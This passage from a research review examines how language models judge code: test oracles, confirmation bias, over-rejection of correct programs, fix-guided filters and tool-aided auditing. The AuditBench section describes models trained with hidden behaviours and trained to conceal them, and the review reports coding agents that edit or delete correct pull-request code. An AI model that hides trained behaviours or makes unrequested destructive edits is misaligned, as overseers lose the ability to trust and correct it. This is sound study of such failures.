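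Replacing the code of the faulty text comparison with a description produced a test that exposed the bug. Across the same 318 methods, this replacement reduced fault-enforcing tests and increased discriminative ones. On bug-free code, it raised about as many false alarms as the usual method. Putting the description next to the faulty code, instead of replacing the code, made little difference. The blinding is only partial because whoever writes the description has seen the code and may describe the fault as intended behaviour.

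Blinding also can't give a model an answer it is unable to work out. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected faulty programs written by five models, discarded the easy faults and kept the hardest one for each task and model, 6,066 in all. They count a fault as triggered when an input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and as detected when the oracle also flags the difference. Sets of model-written tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1 to 2 per cent.

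The experimenters then kept the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the program, and had models write new oracles from the task description. The detection rate rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The best result was for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use real software libraries, where the rate rose from 1.0 to 28.6 per cent. The inputs in that case triggered 77 per cent of the faults, so nearly two thirds of the triggered faults still went undetected.

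The ceiling of about 30 per cent applies to unusually hard faults and would be higher for easier ones. Oddly, detection improved only for sets of tests chosen by mutation score, while the figures for sets chosen by coverage are identical before and after the oracles changed. Hamidi and colleagues explain that only the oracles changed, not the inputs. But detection depends on the oracles, so the new ones may not have been included in the sets chosen by coverage.

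Hiding the code can also leave a model without the names and types it needs to write a working test. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and StarCoder the inputs from tests known to expose 36 Java bugs and asked them for the oracles. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the success rate counts every attempt.

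| Code in the prompt | Oracle told faulty from fixed version | Test compiled | Success among tests that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 49% | 83% |
| The faulty method | 40% | 59% | 68% |
| The whole class, including the fault | 54% | 76% | 70% |

Showing the model the whole class appears to help, but mainly because more of the tests compiled. Among tests that compiled, the oracles were most often right when the model had seen no code. A sensible compromise is to show the model the names and types but hide the method body, as Zhao and colleagues do.

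False alarms may be the biggest problem for a judge. Even when they saw only the description, the models in Huang and colleagues' study wrote an entirely correct set of tests for only 52 per cent of HumanEval tasks. A judge that rejected a program for failing any of these tests would have rejected nearly half of all correct programs. Newer models should do better, but a judge still needs to check that a failed test is itself correct before rejecting the program.

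A clear specification should make such mistakes less likely. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) examined ten bugs in the Java library from the earlier example and found that five models' oracles agreed more with the written requirement than with the program. The experimenters had written each requirement by comparing the faulty and fixed versions, so the requirements covered exactly the behaviour in dispute. A specification written before anyone knew about the bug might not cover that behaviour.

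A model that never sees the program can't choose test inputs for the parts of it that look fragile. One possible solution, suggested by Hamidi and colleagues' procedure, is to have one model read the code and choose the inputs, and another work out the expected outputs from the specification.

### Confirmation bias or trust in the code

Copying the program's behaviour is often sensible, because most code in a mature project works. Where nobody has written a specification, the code may also be the best record of what its developers wanted. Models also seem to infer intention from names. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced meaningful names in developers' tests with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o mini's accuracy at assessing oracles fell from 62.5 to 47.1 per cent.

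Trusting the code is harder to defend when the prompt also contains a good description, as it did in Huang and colleagues' main comparison. But the experimenters deliberately chose faulty code and did not warn the models that it was faulty.

These results also do not clearly demonstrate confirmation bias, which in Nickerson's sense requires an existing belief or hypothesis. A model given code written by someone else may have formed no view of whether it works, and anchoring describes that case better. A model testing code it has just written is more likely to hold the hypothesis that the code is correct, but repeating what is in the prompt would produce the same tests. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the model's judgment of whether the code works without changing the code.

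Even when a judge has good reason to trust a program, relying on that trust makes its test useless. Suppose a program returns the right output for 95 per cent of inputs, and a judge working from the specification gets 80 per cent right. If their mistakes are independent and never match, they will disagree on 24 per cent of inputs, and the program will be right in 79 per cent of those disagreements. The program's output is therefore the better guess. But the disagreement also raises the chance that the program is wrong on that input from 5 to 21 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate. The judge loses this warning if it changes its expected output to match the program's.

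## Deciding whether a program is buggy before writing the test

A judge that trusts a program may write a weak test for it or decide that it needs no test. In *VIBEPASS*, Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a model has to decide whether a program needs a test before writing one. The models in this condition act as judges because they give a verdict on a program, usually one that another model wrote. However, they only write the test, which the experimenters ran afterwards, so they are not full tool-using judges.

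### What makes a test discriminative

The 173 faulty programs are language models' attempts at 76 programming-contest problems, nearly all of medium or hard difficulty. Half of the programs pass at least 71 per cent of the official tests. The usual faults are a missing edge case, a wrong condition or an off-by-one error. For each problem, the experimenters also had a human-written program that passes every official test.

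Call the faulty program B and the accepted one R, and let a test consist of an input x and an expected output y. A discriminative test, as defined earlier, then has to meet three conditions:

- x obeys the problem's rules for inputs
- R(x) = y, so the expected output is right
- B(x) ≠ y, so the faulty program fails

R stands in for a correct program but may itself be faulty. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, found faults in at least 906 of 20,375 accepted programs from AtCoder, one of the two contest sites that supplied the problems.

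Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, worked under two conditions. In one, the models were told that the program had a bug and asked to write a test that exposed it. In the other, they first had to say whether the program was correct, and wrote a test only if they decided it wasn't. The table shows averages across the twelve models, as percentages of all 173 programs.

| | Bug announced | Model decides first |
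|---|---|---|
| Judged buggy | – | 71.4 |
| Valid input | 86.4 | 68.3 |
| Valid input, right expected output | 78.1 | 57.2 |
| Valid input on which B and R differ | 63.8 | 55.9 |
| Discriminative test | 61.3 | 49.9 |

When the prompt mentioned the bug, 86 per cent of inputs were valid but only 61 per cent of tests were discriminative. Most of the shortfall came from valid inputs that both programs handled the same way, like `sum_to(0)` in the earlier example. Wrong expected outputs accounted for much less of it, since the expected output was right for 96 per cent of the inputs that could expose the fault. Only 2.5 per cent of tests had a wrong expected output on an input where the programs differ, so few tests can have copied the faulty program's output.

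Older models found such inputs far less often. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models for an input on which B and R differ, but not for the expected output. The best models succeeded on fewer than 9 per cent of faulty contest programs, even when they could run code. Showing o3-mini a correct solution raised its success rate only from 8.6 to 9.3 per cent. These programs were harder to break than those in *VIBEPASS* because the selection favoured faults that a contest's own tests had missed, so the gap between the two results does not reflect model progress alone.

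### The verdict as a gate

When the models had to decide first, they judged faulty programs to be correct 29 per cent of the time and produced a discriminative test for only 50 per cent of programs. Bansal and colleagues trace 60 per cent of the failures to the initial judgment (the averages above give 57 per cent).

In this design, the judge writes a test only if it first decides the program is buggy. Running the test may show that the program works, which would correct a wrong verdict. But if the judge wrongly decides the program is correct, it runs no test that could reveal the mistake. This is an extreme form of bias in the choice of tests, because believing the program is correct stops the judge from testing it at all.

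The gate can also hide the judge's mistakes from its developer. Doctors call this problem verification bias, which arises when the first test's result determines who gets the decisive one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans received the decisive test. If only patients with a positive first result get the decisive test, the first test will seem to miss fewer cases than it does. Similarly, a developer who checks a judge only on the programs it chose to test will find none of the bugs the judge missed.

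Combining each model's verdicts with its results when told about the bug gives an estimate of how much having to decide first reduced fault detection. For about nine programs in every 100, a model missed the fault when it had to decide first but wrote a discriminative test when told about it. For another 20 or so, it missed the fault and also failed to expose it when told. Removing the decision step could therefore expose at most about a third of the missed faults at the models' current skill, and perhaps fewer, since being told about the bug may itself have made them look harder.

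It is also unclear whether the models reached a verdict before looking for a test. The prompt asked for both together, and the models could reason before answering. A careful model might look for an input that breaks a buggy program, find none, and conclude that the program is correct. The scoring would count this as a mistake of judgment, although what the model failed to do was find an input. Opus 4.6 fits this account, since 91 per cent of its correct verdicts came with a discriminative test. For Nemotron-3 Nano, the weakest model by this measure, the figure was 23 per cent, so it often called a program buggy without being able to prove it.

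The 71 per cent figure for judgment has another limitation. All the programs were faulty, so a model that called every program buggy would have scored 100 per cent.

### Harder programs or a biased search

Bansal and colleagues also grouped the tests from the announced condition by whether the same model had judged the program correctly when it had to give a verdict before writing the test. The models wrote discriminative tests for 71 per cent of the programs they had judged correctly and 34 per cent of those they had judged incorrectly.

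| Model | Judged rightly (%) | Discriminative tests, judged rightly, deciding first (%) | Discriminative tests, judged rightly, bug announced (%) | Discriminative tests, judged wrongly, bug announced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 40 | 39 | 35 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75 | 79 | 74 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 75 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 60 | 73 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 55 | 33 | 66 | 35 |
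| GPT-5 mini | 62 | 73 | 77 | 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 78 | 75 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 85 | 75 | 78 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 | 89 | 82 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 | 91 | 87 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 | 89 | 79 | 27 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 57 | 23 | 53 | 22 |
| Average | 71 | 67 | 71 | 34 |

Some faults are harder to see than others, and that alone could produce the gap between the last two columns. The gap is therefore not enough to show confirmation bias, in which a model searches less thoroughly for faults in a program it believes is correct. Suppose 60 of 100 programs have obvious faults and 40 have obscure ones. A model notices 57 of the obvious faults and 14 of the obscure ones. When told about the bug, it writes a discriminative test for 82 per cent of the obvious faults and 28 per cent of the obscure ones, whatever its verdict was. Its success rate will be 71 per cent on the programs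 it judged correctly and 34 per cent on the others, as in the experiment, even though the verdict had no effect on the tests.

The design also makes bias a less likely explanation. The verdicts and these tests came from separate runs, so when the prompt announced the bug, the model's context contained no earlier verdict that could bias the test. The model might have judged the program favourably again, but the prompt contradicted that judgement. Bansal and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' ability to diagnose faults.

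To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the verdict while keeping the program the same. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, did this with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B chose between two answers and then chose again, usually after advice. The second time, it saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. Every question appeared in both versions, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

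The same control would work for programs. After collecting a judge's verdict, the experimenter would ask for a test of the same program with the verdict visible, hidden or reversed, and would require a test every time. If seeing "this program is correct" lowered the share of discriminative tests for the same programs, the verdict would be causing the drop. If the share was equally low in all three versions for the programs the judge had got wrong, those programs would just be hard. Each version would need several runs because the models' answers vary. Bansal and colleagues ran each of their experiments only once.

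Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, carried out part of such an experiment on older judges. They changed programs only by adding the comment "correct code". The share of faulty Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash recognised as faulty fell from 63.5 to 51.8 per cent. When the judge had to write test cases before its verdict, the comment had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 69.7 to 63.0 per cent. But writing tests first also lowered average accuracy without the comment, from 71.6 to about 67 per cent. Moon and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so the comment could have led the judge either to choose easier tests or to misjudge their results.

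### When announcing the bug helped

Telling the models that a program had a bug raised the share of programs with a discriminative test from 18 to 52 per cent for GPT-5 nano and from 13 to 39 per cent for Nemotron. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, the share changed by less than one percentage point.

Among programs a model had judged correctly, announcing the bug helped in only six of the twelve cases (middle columns of the table). Bansal and colleagues suggest that stronger models can rely on their own judgment, and that the announcement forces them to write tests even when they are unsure. But this comparison favours deciding first, because it includes only programs whose bug the model noticed in that run, perhaps because it had already thought of an input that fails. With the bug announced, the model had to find a failing input again. Some of the differences are also tiny. GPT-5.2's 3-point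 advantage when deciding first amounts to about five programs.

Being told about the bug helped weaker models partly for reasons that had little to do with suspicion. When GPT-5 nano had to decide first whether a program was buggy, it found an input that could expose the fault for 35 per cent of programs, but gave the right expected output for only about half of those. When it was told about the bug, it gave the right output for nine in ten. Nemotron and Gemini 3.1 Pro also made more mistakes in the expected output when they had to decide first, and the results don't show why.

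### Repairs guided by a bad test

A test that misses the fault can also hinder repair after the verdict. Bansal and colleagues asked 11 of the models to repair faulty programs. On average, the models fixed 47.6 per cent when they knew only that there was a bug, 45.9 per cent when the prompt included a test the same model had written earlier, and 41.6 per cent when they first had to write a new test themselves.

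When both the earlier test and the new one exposed the fault, writing a test made almost no difference, with 64.2 per cent of repairs succeeding with a test and 63.9 per cent without. The overall loss must therefore come from the other programs, about half of the total, where the repair rate must have fallen by more than 10 points. This supports Bansal and colleagues' conclusion that a self-written test that misses the fault is worse than no test. The difficulty of the programs can't explain the loss, because the same models repaired more of the same programs without a test.

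Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* summary attributes the harm to models anchoring on the bad test, which leads them to change the wrong part of the program. Writing the test may also use up effort that a weak model needs for the repair. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did 28 points worse when it had to write the test during the repair than when the test was supplied, even in cases where both tests exposed the fault.

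Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that older models struggled to improve programs for simple tasks when they relied on the results of their own tests, which were often wrong. The models did better when they saw the program's intermediate values but not whether it had passed. They were repairing code rather than judging it, but wrong test results could also mislead a judge that writes a critique for a developer.

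### Testing every program

The obvious way to stop a judge's early verdict from deciding which programs get tested is to test every program. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, coding agents saw the problem and one correct solution, but neither the programs under test nor any verdict on them. The agents wrote up to 50 inputs per problem, and the experimenters ran all of them on every program. Each of the five agents caught between 92 and 93 per cent of known logic faults, close to the official tests' 94 per cent.

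That is far above the 50 per cent in *VIBEPASS*, but the task was easier. The agents had many attempts instead of one, and the expected outputs came from several accepted programs. Many of the faults were also easy to trigger, since the same number of random inputs caught about 83 per cent. A judge evaluating a new program rarely has accepted solutions to compare it with.

In a large project, a judge can't test everything thoroughly, so it has to decide where to look. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents whole code repositories without pointing them to any particular bug, then checked their reports against 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Agents that audited a whole repository in one session found fewer than 1 per cent of these bugs. Splitting the files into small groups, with a separate session for each, raised the share found roughly tenfold. The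 best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 20.8 per cent. The split may have helped because an agent could no longer skip most of the files, although shorter sessions have other advantages. Repeating the audit with the same model would probably add less than using a different reviewer, because the bugs reported in separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other far more than with the bugs the maintainers fixed.

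Testing every program would also add false alarms. When models in *VIBEPASS* were told that a program had a bug, about 8 per cent of the tests they wrote had a valid input but a wrong expected output. If a judge wrote similar tests for every program and rejected each program that failed, it might catch as many as nine more faults per 100 faulty programs, but it could also reject about eight of every 100 correct ones.

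## Code reviewers that find faults in correct programs

A judge can reject a correct program because of how a developer words the request, even without running a bad test. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave judges a short task description and a Python function and asked whether the function met the description. The judges had no tools, so they had to decide by reading. Jin and Chen call the tendency to reject correct code "over-correction".

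The tasks, more than 700 in all, came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a small set of algorithm problems with known bugs). Each task had a correct program and a faulty one. The detection rate is the share of faulty programs that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects.

The first prompt asked only for "yes" or "no". The second also asked for a short reason. The third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was "no". Each cell below gives the false-alarm rates for the three prompts in that order.

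| Model | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 59 / 73 | 36 / 74 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 / 23 / 34 | 35 / 35 / 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 / 34 / 36 | 59 / 56 / 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 / 87 / 84 | 75 / 92 / 88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 / 31 / 49 | 61 / 48 / 74 |

Asking for a reason had no consistent effect on false alarms, doubling GPT-4o's and reducing Mistral's. Asking for a fix as well raised the false-alarm rate in every model except Llama, which was already rejecting nearly everything.

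On MBPP, moving from the first prompt to the third led GPT-4o to catch at most 19 more faulty programs but also to reject 267 more correct ones. It was about 2.7 times as likely to reject a faulty program as a correct one under the first prompt, but only about 1.1 times as likely under the third. If one program in five is faulty, a rejection raises the probability of a fault from 20 to 40 per cent under the first prompt, but only to 22 per cent under the third.

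Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of these false alarms may be fair readings of a vague description. Vague descriptions can't explain the increase, because the programs and descriptions were the same under all three prompts. The absolute rates are less dependable. In their earlier experiment, GPT-4o rejected 48 per cent of correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, compared with 26 per cent here.

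Most of these models are old, but newer ones also edit correct code. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), coding agents were told to review and fix five pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that were already correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80 per cent and deleted the new feature in the rest. When an external checker reported nothing to fix, the agents left the code alone every time. The instruction to "review and fix" evidently made it hard for these agents to conclude that nothing was wrong, though five pull requests are a small sample and an unnecessary edit may be harmless.

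### Why asking for a fix produces faults

Jin and Chen suggest that a model that has to justify its answer and then patch the code starts to treat the code as if it needs a patch. In this report's terms, the request supplies a leading hypothesis.

The order of the output supports part of this, because the judges gave their verdict before writing the explanation and the fix. Writing them can't have changed the verdict, so reading the instruction to write them apparently did. The third prompt is also lopsided, since both of its later steps apply only if the judge answers "no".

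But Jin and Chen didn't isolate the cause. They note that a longer prompt may also imply a stricter standard, such as good style or speed. The judges' reasons are evidence against a stricter standard for style or speed, because few of the 4,190 false alarms with a written reason concerned either. In nearly half, the judges alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14 per cent, they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. They alleged a mistake at a boundary in 13 per cent and misread the description in 12 per cent.

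An obvious remedy is to stop asking the judge for a fix. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tried two prompts that did this. One had the judge list the program's requirements and check each in turn. The other had it describe the required and actual behaviour separately, then compare them. With the second prompt, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval fell from 48 to 15 per cent. Results on MBPP were mixed, and the experiment included only correct programs, so a prompt that only made the judge more lenient would have scored just as well.

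### The Fix-guided Verification Filter

In the 2026 paper, Jin and Chen keep the request for a fix and use the fix as evidence. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter starts when a judge rejects a program and proposes a corrected one:

1. GPT-4o writes extra tests from the task description and its examples.
2. The filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's own tests and on the extra ones.
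3. It compares the results and either keeps the rejection or reverses it.

| Original | Proposed fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary, so the filter accepts the program |
| Passes | Fails | The fix did damage, so the filter accepts the program |
| Fails | Passes | The fault was real, so the rejection stands |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests may be wrong, so the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, the rejection stands |

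Jin and Chen print no example of a false alarm that the filter removed, but the earlier `sum_to` function can illustrate one. This is the correct version, which has to return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))
```

Suppose a judge rejects it because it "does not handle zero or negative numbers" and proposes this fix:

```python
def sum_to(n):
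    if n < 1:
        return 0
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))
```

The original already returns 0 when n is below 1, because Python's `range` is then empty. Both versions return 15 for 5, 1 for 1, and 0 for both 0 and −3, so the alleged fault, though plausible, doesn't affect behaviour, and the filter accepts the program. If the alleged fault had instead been an off-by-one error, and the fix had changed `n + 1` to `n`, the fixed version would have returned 10 for 5 and failed, and the filter would again have accepted the original.

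Now suppose the judge's fix raises an error for negative numbers, and GPT-4o makes the same unwarranted assumption and writes a test that expects this error. The original program fails the test and the fix passes, so the result appears to confirm the false alarm. This is the oracle problem again, and it is most likely when one model writes both the fix and the tests.

The table shows averages over the five judges, all using the third prompt. The detection rates are calculated from Jin and Chen's results for each model.

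| Benchmark | False alarms, before and after | Detection, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 96.3% → 95.4% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 95.6% → 95.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 85.5% → 83.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the false alarms and reduced detection very little. The small changes in detection are partly noise. Gemini's detection rate rose slightly on two benchmarks, and the filter can't raise detection because it only turns rejections into acceptances.

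These results depend heavily on the benchmarks' tests. The correct programs are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, so they should pass those tests, and a developer who had the tests could avoid nearly all the false alarms by running them instead of using the judge. Jin and Chen don't make that comparison. The remaining false alarms probably came mostly from bad extra tests, although Jin and Chen don't report how often the filter produced each outcome. A judge of new code would have only the extra tests, and nobody has measured how the filter performs with those alone. Weak tests cause the opposite mistake, because the filter reverses the judge's rejection of a faulty program that passes them. Jin and Chen blame thin tests for the loss of detection on QuixBugs.

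Other work supports the principle that an alleged fault should have to be demonstrated in the program's behaviour. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them told to attack the claim, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. One test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### When "look for faults" asks for confirmation

A developer who wants a judge to try to falsify its hypothesis may write "look for faults" in the prompt. This asks for disconfirming evidence if the judge's leading hypothesis is that the program works, but if the judge already suspects a fault, it asks for more support for that suspicion. A reviewer's note may have caused the suspicion, and Brown and colleagues found that false notes saying a program fails usually did more damage than false notes saying it works. To find out that the suspicion is wrong,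 the judge has to run the input on which it expects the program to fail.

A developer therefore needs to know whether a judge more often misses faults or reports false ones, because judges differ. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), models judged whether programs satisfied stated properties, and 1,069 of their 1,217 wrong answers missed a violation. *SLMJury* (2026) likewise found that its three best small judges made 60 to 65 per cent of their errors by accepting wrong answers. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites a mathematics verifier that accepted only 2 per cent of wrong responses and rejected 39 per cent of right ones.

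Asking for repairs can help when judges lean towards acceptance, as some judges of mathematical proofs do. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small models often passed flawed olympiad proofs, sometimes after supplying the missing argument themselves. One of their prompts tells the judge to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairs. A similar request misled Jin and Chen's judges, but here it exposed gaps that the judge would otherwise have filled without comment.

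### Detection and false alarms together

A fault-seeking prompt usually raises detection, because a judge that rejects more programs also rejects more faulty ones. The prompt's value therefore depends on how many false alarms come with that gain. The table compares a milder and a stricter instruction in three experiments, two of which the text below introduces.

| Experiment | Milder and stricter instruction | Detection | False alarms |
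|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, GPT-4o on MBPP | Verdict only; explain and fix | 96% → about 100% | 36% → 88% |
| Shahriar and colleagues, average of eight models | Verify that the code follows guidelines; identify violations | 65% → 85% | 66% → 85% |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini on proofs | One check; several checks, reject if any finds a flaw | 66% → 82% | 8% → 15% |

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked models whether C and C++ functions had security flaws. Across all their changes of wording and context, detection and false alarms rose and fell almost equally, an effect they compare to a volume knob. The comparison fits these models, but the task made the result hard to avoid. Even with a neutral prompt, the models flagged safe functions nearly as often as vulnerable ones. Because they could barely tell the two apart, a prompt that made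 them flag more vulnerable functions would also make them flag more safe ones. The prompt also limited explanations to ten words and told the models not to write out their thinking.

Their detection rate also counts a rejection as correct even if the judge names the wrong flaw. When a note about the code's author led GPT-5.2 to flag nine vulnerable functions that it had previously called safe, it identified the real flaw in only two.

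The proof judges had a better trade-off, gaining 16 points of detection for 7 more points of false alarms. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had the judge check the whole proof and then progressively smaller parts, and reject the proof as soon as one check found an error. They then read a sample of the false alarms. Of GPT-5's 20, nine identified serious errors that the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor slips, and two were nonsense. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. They were reviewing their own method, but the contrast suggests that a strong judge's false-alarm rate may partly reflect the human graders' mistakes.

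Naik and colleagues checked whether their judge had found the right error. Their harshest prompt tells the judge to assume that the proof is wrong until convinced otherwise, and with it GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified the error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Across the 12 prompts in that set, false alarms on correct proofs reached 37.3 per cent. They then built a panel of 12 calls to the same model, some with a general grading prompt and others with specialised ones, and accepted a proof if at least eight calls did. The panel had a detection rate of 86 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. Merging all the instructions into one prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt, so a developer can't get the panel's benefit by listing more things to look for.

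Tools can improve both rates at once. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. They also give a rule for how suspicious a reviewer should be. A finding is worth reporting if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

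is above zero. Suppose a real fault caught early saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A finding is then worth reporting if it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being right. With one faulty program in five, GPT-4o's rejections on MBPP just pass that threshold when the prompt asks only for a verdict, and fall well short when it also asks for a fix.

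## Auditors handed a finding by another tool

A judge's suspicion or confidence often comes from another program. A developer may first run a scanner or an auditing agent and put its findings in the judge's prompt. Such a finding usually points to something the judge can inspect, unlike an expert's bare opinion that a run failed. The judge can still err by accepting the finding without checking it, or by checking little else.

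### Investigators given another tool's summaries

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or withholding information from people who might harm animals. They combined two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 target models.

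An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if a classifier matched any guess to the actual behaviour. With each set of tools, the agent made 16 runs per target, or 64 per behaviour. The agent resembles a tool-using judge because it probes another system before reporting on it, but it has to discover what is wrong rather than pass or fail a piece of work.

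In one condition, the agent also had results from Petri, an auditing program in which one model holds test conversations with the target and another scores them. Petri had run 106 scenarios three times on each target. The agent could read summaries of the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour and open the transcripts.

Agents that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as agents without them. In half of these runs, the agents used their probes to test hypotheses from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Overall success fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. The last row of the table is calculated from those overall rates.

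| Hidden behaviour | Found without summaries | Found with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Protects animals by withholding information | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| The other 12 behaviours | about 241 of 768 runs | about 199 of 768 runs |

Petri's conversations run for up to 15 turns, which probably helped expose deference that a single question often misses. But its standard scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues note in a blog post that these scenarios don't closely match the planted behaviours. A model that protects animals could go through many of them without animals coming up.

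Fewer probes would be reasonable if the summaries covered the right topics, since Petri had already held more than 300 conversations with each target. The summaries didn't directly use up the agent's budget, because the limit counted only what the agent wrote. The animal-welfare result is the clearest sign of harm. Agents almost always found the animal-welfare behaviour just by talking to the target, but often missed it once they had a report about other things.

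This looks more like anchoring than confirmation bias. The agents took their topics from the report, much as some search agents settle on whichever document comes first, but there is no evidence that they tested those topics unfairly. They also misread some good evidence. The summaries directly described one target becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents took this for sycophancy.

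Other leads helped the auditors. One tool lists concepts active inside the target model. When the target had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the tool listed AI governance and regulation. Agents with this tool questioned the target about AI policy and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 for agents without it.

An auditor can also get stuck on a lead it found itself. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that a single agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses and solved an audit of a model with a hidden goal 13 per cent of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Four independent runs would have about a 43 per cent chance of at least one success, so the extra attempts could explain the gain even if each agent fixated as much as before.

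### Alarms and assurances from a code analyser

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether judges believe a tool's findings without checking them. The judges, which had no tools of their own, read a C or C++ function with notes from a code analyser and decided whether it contained a security flaw. Each function came in two versions, one vulnerable and one fixed by the developers.

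A typical flaw is a missing check that an index is within range. An alarm is a note that such a check is missing, and an assurance is a note that it is present. In the false conditions, the judge received an assurance about the vulnerable function or an alarm about the fixed one. Liu and Gao compared its verdicts with those it gave after true notes about the same operations, so only the truth of the notes differed. Reading the function carefully was enough to identify the false notes.

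The first two columns of results show the change from true notes to false ones. The last column shows how often the judge's answer disputed a false note.

| Judge | Vulnerable functions detected, false assurance | Fixed functions cleared, false alarm | Disputed: assurance / alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% | 28% / 80% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% | 14% / 49% |
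| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% | 7% / 26% |
| Qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% | 45% / 36% |

The figures for DeepSeek-v4-pro come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy on fixed functions in any of the 11 configurations. The dispute rates come from a search for telltale phrases, which misses some disputes, but human and model annotators confirmed the gap for the DeepSeek judges.

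Liu and Gao suggest that a judge responds to an alarm about a missing check by looking for the check, and finds it if it exists, whereas an assurance gives the judge a reason to move on. Assurances may also be harder to refute because the judge has to establish that something is absent. But when DeepSeek-chat had to check each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76 per cent of the false assurances and 79 per cent of the false alarms. It could evidently have caught most of the false assurances, although it was less likely to catch every one in a given function.

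The same check makes the handling of alarms look less impressive. DeepSeek-chat refuted only 2 per cent of true assurances but 45 per cent of true alarms. It was therefore 38 times as likely to refute an assurance when it was false as when it was true (0.76 ÷ 0.02), but only about 1.8 times as likely for an alarm (0.79 ÷ 0.45). Some of the judge's success with false alarms may come from a general reluctance to believe alarms. That would also help to explain why giving two of the DeepSeek judges everything the analyser had correctly reported raised their accuracy by just 2 points.

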